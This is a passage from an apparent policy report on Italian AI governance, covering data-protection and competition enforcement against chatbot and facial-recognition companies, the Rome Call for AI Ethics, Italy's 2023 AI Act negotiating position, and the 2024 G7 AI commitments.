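| Clearview AI (US) | None | €20 million fine and deletion order, 2022 | No payment publicly known |
| Clothoff (British Virgin Islands) | None known | Urgent order, October 2025 | No public sign that the Garante has lifted it |
| Grok (US) | Ireland | Warning to users, December 2025 | Irish investigation opened in February 2026 |
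| City of Trento | Not relevant | €50,000 fine, January 2024 | Unclear whether the city appealed |

Replika, made by Luka, offers chatbots that act as a friend or partner. In 2023 the Garante stopped Luka from processing Italian users' data because of the risks to children and emotionally fragile people, and later suspended the order on conditions. It then fined Luka for much the same failings as in OpenAI's case: no proven legal basis, a poor privacy notice and no age checks. In *AI*, its press release on the fine, the Garante also announced a new inquiry into how Luka trained its model. Luka cannot rely on the Rome judgment in the same way, because it had no EU establishment when the Garante reached its final decision, and opening an office now would be too late to help.

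The Garante had the same grounds for jurisdiction when it fined Character.AI, which lets users talk to invented characters. It objected to the company's privacy information and age checks, and to its delay in assessing risks and appointing an EU representative. Multiplayer.it's *Il Garante della Privacy multa Character.AI per violazioni nella protezione dei dati* reports that it also ordered private settings by default for minors' accounts. A representative receives letters from the authorities but does not count as an establishment, so the appointment did not bring the company under the one-stop shop.

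The Garante clearly had competence over DeepSeek, but its practical power was limited. The two Chinese companies behind the chatbot told it that they did not operate in Italy and that EU law did not apply to them. On 30 January 2025 the Garante blocked their processing of Italian users' data. The app had already disappeared from the Italian Apple and Google stores, but people could still open the website. In June 2025 AGCM opened a case about what DeepSeek was telling its Italian users, so Cross-Border Data Forum's description of the service as effectively excluded from the Italian market seems too strong.

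Clearview AI is an even clearer example of the problem. It collected billions of photographs of faces from the web and sold searches of them to police forces. It denied that the GDPR applied to it, but the Garante found that it was monitoring people in Italy. An Italian authority can hardly collect a fine from a company that has no office, staff or bank account in the EU. OpenAI had a reason to cooperate in 2023 because it wanted its Italian users back, but Clearview had no comparable business in Italy to lose.

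Clothoff makes fake nude pictures from photographs of clothed people. Its operator is based in the British Virgin Islands, so the Garante faces the same difficulty. The Garante's *Relazione sull'attività 2025* describes a separate warning to people who use Grok, ChatGPT or Clothoff to make deepfakes without consent. Warning users in Italy avoids the problem of competence, and prosecutors can now use the new deepfake offence to charge people who spread such images. The Garante also reminded providers to design their services lawfully. But X, which offers Grok within its social network, has its EU headquarters in Ireland, and the DPC opened the investigation of the company.

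The Trento case raised none of these issues. The city had recorded video and sound in its streets and analysed social media messages for two EU-funded research projects on urban safety. The Garante found that the city lacked a sufficient legal basis, had not properly anonymised the data and had shared them with partners. The GDPR's one-stop shop does not apply when a public body processes data for its public tasks, so no foreign authority could take over the case. The city was also in Italy, so the Garante could easily order it to delete the data.

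### What AGCM can do under other laws

The one-stop shop does not apply to the consumer and competition law that AGCM enforces. AGCM suspected that DeepSeek did not warn users clearly enough that its chatbot could invent facts, a problem often called hallucination. It closed the case around the turn of 2026, without a fine or a finding of an infringement, after DeepSeek made binding commitments that included clearer warnings in Italian. DeepSeek made these commitments even though it had told the Garante that it did not operate in Italy.

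The case against Meta is about competition. In July 2025 AGCM began to investigate whether Meta had abused WhatsApp's dominant position by building its Meta AI assistant into the app. AGCM later widened the investigation to cover new contract terms that barred rival chatbots from WhatsApp, and in December it ordered Meta to suspend those terms while the investigation continued. Meta called the order flawed, but exempted Italian phone numbers from the ban and then introduced charges for rival chatbots. The European Commission had opened its own case in December, leaving Italy out so that AGCM could continue. AGCM originally gave itself until the end of 2026 to reach a final decision. A Garante case against Meta over the use of personal data would normally have gone to Ireland's data protection authority.

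The Court of Cassation has since limited when AGCM can act alone in cases involving personal data. AGCM had fined the motorway toll company Telepass €2 million for not telling users that it shared their data with insurers. The Council of State, the highest administrative court, annulled the fine because AGCM had not consulted the Garante, and the Court of Cassation rejected AGCM's appeal in June 2026. According to *Sezioni Unite della Cassazione* (Sarzana, 2026), AGCM can proceed alone only if the Garante raises no objection or fails to answer within a reasonable time. This requirement should have little effect on cases about false answers, but it should matter a great deal when a case concerns how a chatbot company uses conversations.

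### The investigation of the Garante's board

In January 2026 prosecutors in Rome opened a criminal investigation into all four members of the Garante's board, and the financial police searched its offices. The prosecutors suspected embezzlement and corruption, partly over the members' use of public money for expenses. The investigation followed reports by the television programme *Report*. Guido Scorza, a lawyer and the Garante's best-known voice on AI, resigned two days after the search. The other three, including the president, Pasquale Stanzione, stayed in office. All four denied wrongdoing, and the allegations remain unproven.

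All four members had taken part in the decision to fine OpenAI, but the Court of Rome annulled the fine for reasons unrelated to their conduct. The investigation matters more for the Garante's authority in future cases, especially now that it has a new role under the AI Act. In July 2026 the Garante still listed only three members. The board's term ends in 2027, according to ADVANT Nctm (2026), and parliament will then have to elect a new board.

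## What "human-centred AI" has meant in Italian diplomacy

Italian ministers have promised "human-centred AI" at the Vatican, in Brussels and at the G7, the group of seven large industrial democracies that Italy chaired in 2024. The phrase means roughly that AI should serve people and stay under their control. Law 132/2025 has its own version, an "anthropocentric" approach, but no treaty defines the idea and hardly anyone opposes it. What it means in practice depends on who has made specific commitments under that label and what happens if they don't keep them.

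### The Rome Call for AI Ethics

On 28 February 2020 Paola Pisano, then minister for innovation, signed the Rome Call for AI Ethics on Italy's behalf. The Pontifical Academy for Life, a Vatican body that works mainly on bioethics, had sponsored the text. According to Rome Call's *The Call for AI Ethics was signed in Rome* (2022), the other first signatories were the Academy's president Archbishop Vincenzo Paglia, executives from Microsoft and IBM, and the head of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization.

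The Pontifical Academy for Life's *Rome Call for AI Ethics* (2020) contains six principles:

- transparency: AI systems must in principle be explainable;
- inclusion: everyone should be able to benefit from AI;
- responsibility: people who design and deploy AI must act responsibly and openly;
- impartiality: nobody should create biased systems or act on their bias;
- reliability: systems must work dependably;
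- security and privacy: systems must be secure and respect users' privacy.

The signatories call the use of AI under these principles "algor-ethics", a term Pope Francis had used in 2019. It means considering ethics from the start of an algorithm's development. A bank that wanted to automate loan decisions, for example, would have to work out at the design stage how to explain a refusal to a customer.

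An obvious objection to the Rome Call is that nobody enforces it. The text created no monitoring body, reporting duty or penalty. In 2020 the sponsors expressed only a "desire to work together" on the principles. Rome Call's web page *The Call* now describes a commitment to "follow and comply with" them, but a company can still sign, change nothing and remain on the list. Such declarations also raise the suspicion that companies sign them to avoid new laws. Fortune (2020) pointed out that Microsoft and IBM belonged to the Partnership on AI, which some critics accused of using its influence to weaken regulation.

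Paglia answered that the signing was "a starting point". He wanted a common language that other companies and governments could adopt, and he said that joining would cost companies money when they developed and sold their products. Francis later offered a better defence in his G7 address (full text in Holy See Press Office, *Participation of the Holy Father Francis in the G7 at Borgo*, 2024). He argued that people who rank values differently may never agree on a single ranking, but they can still share principles for settling particular dilemmas.

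The suspicion that signatories want to avoid laws is weaker for the Rome Call than for other declarations, because its signatories asked for new regulation, especially of facial recognition, and for a possible "duty of explanation". They did not ask for a ban on facial recognition, so Italy could sign the Call in 2020 and let police use live facial recognition in 2026 without contradicting the text, provided that the law set conditions.

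The list of signatories has grown a good deal, without making the commitment any stricter. Representatives of Judaism, Christianity and Islam signed in January 2023, as L'Osservatore Romano's *The life and future of a human being must not be left* (2023) reported. A meeting in Hiroshima in July 2024 brought together eleven world religions and added sixteen signatories, and the chipmaker Qualcomm joined in June 2025.

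### The 2023 non-paper on foundation models

In November 2023, in the last weeks of EU negotiations over the AI Act, Italy, France and Germany circulated a non-paper, an informal document that sets out a negotiating position without binding anyone. The main dispute was about foundation models. A proposed two-tier compromise set basic duties for all such models and stricter ones for the most powerful. Ministers from the three countries had met in Rome on 30 October to discuss it.

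In Italy, France and Germany's *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023), the three governments rejected both tiers. Their argument ran as follows:

1. The AI Act regulates what people do with AI, and not the technology itself.
2. The risks of AI come from its uses.
3. The law should therefore cover AI systems that companies offer for particular applications, and leave the underlying models to codes of conduct.
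4. Untested rules for models would hold back European companies in a global race.

They called the alternative "mandatory self-regulation". Each developer would have to publish a model card, which is a technical summary with details such as the number of parameters, the intended uses and limits, and the results of bias and security tests. An AI governance body could write guidelines and check the cards, and companies could report developers that broke the code. There would be no penalties at first. The EU could introduce them later if developers repeatedly failed to correct breaches, and only after an impact assessment.

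Italy was probably the junior partner in this. IAPP's *After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure* reported that France and Germany led the resistance, out of concern for home-grown companies such as Mistral. But the position also fitted what Italy had wanted all along. In a briefing on the negotiations, the Camera dei deputati, Italy's lower house, described the government's approach as "umano-centrica" (human-centred) and said this called for simpler and clearer definitions. Under this label, the government wanted companies to assess their own systems and small firms to carry lighter burdens, but it was also open to assessments of AI's impact on fundamental rights and asked for AI used to assist judges to be classed as high-risk.

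Italy's own AI researchers objected. On 26 November, Giannotti, Pedreschi, Bengio and colleagues (2023), in *Lettera aperta della comunità scientifica per la regolamentazione dei modelli generativi*, asked the government to support clear rules for models. The signatories included the FAIR foundation and the CINI laboratory, both central to the research network that Italy's strategies had promoted. They argued that a small Italian firm building a product on someone else's model would carry all the legal responsibility for it without controlling the model, while the few large developers, mostly from outside Europe, would carry none. They also argued that experience had already shown that model cards and voluntary codes were not enough. AI4People's *The AI Act and the defense of the public good* (2023) was harsher, accusing the three governments of representing non-European interests.

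The researchers' argument is convincing because it undermines the second premise. Bias, invented facts and security flaws can enter a model during training, before anyone has chosen a use for it. The small firm might learn of such a flaw from a model card but would usually be unable to fix it.

The three governments lost on the main point. Under the AI Act, every maker of a general-purpose model must have a copyright policy. Makers must also document the model and inform the companies that build on it, unless the model is free, open-source and without "systemic risk". The Act presumes such a risk once training takes more than 10²⁵ calculations. Makers of models with systemic risk must also test the models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattacks. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Two of the non-paper's ideas survived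 in a weaker form. Makers can use a code of practice to show that they comply, and the Act delayed fines for them until August 2026, a year after the duties began.

### What the 2024 G7 summit delivered

Meloni hosted the G7 leaders at Borgo Egnazia, in the southern region of Apulia, in June 2024, and in their communiqué they promised an "inclusive, human-centered, digital transformation". A communiqué is a political promise between governments, so no court can enforce it and it places no duty on companies. Three of its AI commitments can be checked against later results.

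The first was an action plan on AI at work, which the G7 labour ministers agreed in Cagliari that September. TUAC, which represents trade unions at the OECD, welcomed the promises to consult workers and promote collective bargaining over AI, but its enthusiasm was limited, and it titled its response *Labour Ministers agree G7 AI plan, but ignore cost-of-living and climate crises*. The leaders agreed in 2025 to take the plan further, and the follow-up included the Government of Canada's *Compendium of best practices for a human-centered development*. Decree 179/2026, which requires a human decision before a dismissal, gives Italian workers far more than anything in the G7 plan.

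The leaders also promised to monitor the Hiroshima Process code of conduct, a voluntary code for developers of advanced AI from Japan's 2023 G7 presidency. Companies could endorse the code without telling anyone how they applied it. Italian officials drafted a reporting framework with the OECD's help and tested it with 20 organisations in ten countries between July and September 2024, according to Italy's Department for Digital Transformation in *The G7 Tech and Digital Ministerial Meeting’s Joint Statement*.

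The OECD opened the framework in February 2025. Participants describe in their own words how they manage risks, and the OECD publishes the answers. The OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency* announced that 19 organisations had reported in the first round, and Observatorio Global UDLAP put the total at 24 by late 2025. This small group could include many of the most important developers, since Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had all pledged to take part. The leaders had also wanted a "brand" for participants, which became a list on the OECD's website. CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation* reports that being listed is neither an endorsement nor a certificate. In June 2026 the OECD (2026) presented a revised version with a simpler process meant to attract smaller firms.

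The most tangible result is the AI Hub for Sustainable Development, which Italy's industry ministry runs with the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP). It supports African AI companies as part of the Mattei Plan, Meloni's programme of cooperation with African countries. Meloni explained the choice of region in her summit speech, *President Meloni's opening address at the working session 'Artificial Intelligence, Energy, Africa-Mediterranean'* (2024), in which she rejected the idea of the "West against the rest" and promised Africa cooperation between equals.

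The hub opened in Rome on 20 June 2025 with 25 partnerships, according to UNDP's *G7-Endorsed AI Hub for Sustainable Development Launches in Rome* (2025). The following February it announced 1.5 million hours of computing on graphics processors, the chips used for most AI work, for 130 African innovators. This averages about 11,500 hours each, or one processor running continuously for 16 months. That is enough to adapt a small model to a local language, but far too little to train a leading one. Crane AI Labs, for instance, has used the Leonardo supercomputer to process Luganda, a language spoken in Uganda.

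UNDP's *Africa's AI Builders Go Global* (2026) describes seven more partnerships that African companies signed with Italian and other European organisations in Bologna in June 2026. How much the hub itself has added is less clear, because one of its main programmes accepted only ventures that already had a working product, and some might have found computing time elsewhere. UNDP's *Nairobi AI Forum 2026 Drives AI Adoption and Impact* (2026) describes the hub's largest project, a plan to raise up to $10 billion and create as many as 45 million jobs by 2035, which the partners had only begun to design.

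### Pope Francis at the summit

On 14 June 2024 Francis became the first pope to take part in a G7 summit. Meloni had invited him to speak about AI, and his argument was more demanding than anything the leaders signed. It can be set out in five steps:

1. AI is a tool, so whether it does good or harm depends on its use. People used the first flint knives both to cut hides and to kill each other.
2. Unlike a knife, AI can adapt to its task and make choices without the person who uses it.
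3. Choosing is different from deciding. A machine selects an option by fixed criteria or statistics. A person who decides also needs practical wisdom, which Greek philosophers called *phronesis*, to weigh what is at stake for others.
4. People must therefore keep the power to decide about their own lives, with "proper human control" over what machines choose.
5. No machine should ever choose to kill a human being, so states should ultimately ban lethal autonomous weapons.

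The third step is the easiest to dispute, since a sceptic could reply that people also select options by criteria, only less consistently. But the conclusion about weapons does not depend on the distinction. It can rest on responsibility, because a court can try a soldier or a commander for an unlawful killing but not a machine.

Francis recognised that the fourth step is difficult in practice. He gave the example of software that predicts whether a prisoner will reoffend, which judges may use when they consider home confinement. The judge formally decides, but the prediction may in effect determine the outcome. It can also reflect prejudices in the data, and it cannot account for a prisoner who changes. Law 132/2025 reserves the decision for the judge, but it cannot ensure that a busy judge will question the prediction.

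| Issue | Pope Francis | G7 leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | Ban them, starting with more human control | Called for a framework for responsible military use, with no ban |
| Courts | Warned that software may in effect decide a prisoner's future | AI must not interfere with judges' decisions |
| Inequality | Warned of greater injustice between nations and between classes | Promised to close digital divides and welcomed the AI Hub |
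| Politics | Politicians must create the conditions for good use | Promised closer coordination, while each country keeps its own approach |

The G7 leaders' position was closest to Pope Francis's on the use of AI in the courts. On weapons, they thanked him for his contribution but took a much weaker position than his, encouraging more states to endorse two non-binding declarations on the responsible military use of AI. Those declarations call for compliance with international law, which already applies to every weapon.

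Italy's position lies somewhere in between. In UN talks on autonomous weapons, it has favoured a two-tier approach that would ban weapons operating wholly outside human control and regulate the rest. Under this approach, a weapon could still select its own targets within limits set by a commander, which Francis's rule would forbid.

### Meloni's "Italian way"

Three months before the summit, Meloni (2024) said in *President Meloni’s video message to the event ‘L'Intelligenza Artificiale per l'Italia’* that there "can and must be an Italian way" to develop and govern AI. She announced €1 billion of investment through CDP Venture Capital and promised a national law with rules in addition to the EU's. Law 132/2025 narrowed both promises. The €1 billion became a maximum that also covers other sectors, and Article 3(5) ruled out duties for AI systems beyond the EU's. The distinctly Italian rules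 that remain are mostly those for professionals, doctors and courts, together with new criminal offences.

In her speeches, Meloni repeatedly expresses the fear that AI can replace the intellect itself, whereas she argues that earlier machines replaced physical labour and left people free to think. In *President Meloni's video message to the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), she warned that more and more workers could become useless, wealth could become even more concentrated and the middle classes could disappear. She wanted governments and companies to keep AI "human-scale, human-controlled and human-centred", and called for global governance that respected national differences.

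Her remedies are modest compared with that diagnosis. In Seoul she offered the G7 action plan on work and more cooperation between governments and business. Decode39's *PM Meloni* summarises her message to a conference on AI and employment, in which she proposed ethical rules, investment in skills and protection for the quality of jobs. Training helps workers whose tasks change, but it does much less for people whose skills no employer needs, which is the danger she describes.

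At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, industry minister Adolfo Urso presented Italy's approach as part of a European "third way" between the United States and China, according to Prima Pagina News. He also said that the EU had defined the AI Act at Italy's instigation. This is doubtful, because the European Commission proposed the Act in 2021 and Italy spent the last weeks of the negotiations resisting binding rules for foundation models. The third way is also not very independent of American companies, since Microsoft and Amazon provide cloud computing for the AI Hub. In February 2026, Italy's ambassador to Kenya linked the Hub to Italy's plans for the AI summit in India.

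EU policy has since moved towards what Italy wanted in 2023. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 relaxed and postponed parts of the AI Act, although it is unclear how much Italian ministers contributed to this. The postponed duties include human oversight of AI used in hiring and credit scoring, the part of EU law closest to the human control that Meloni and Francis both called for.
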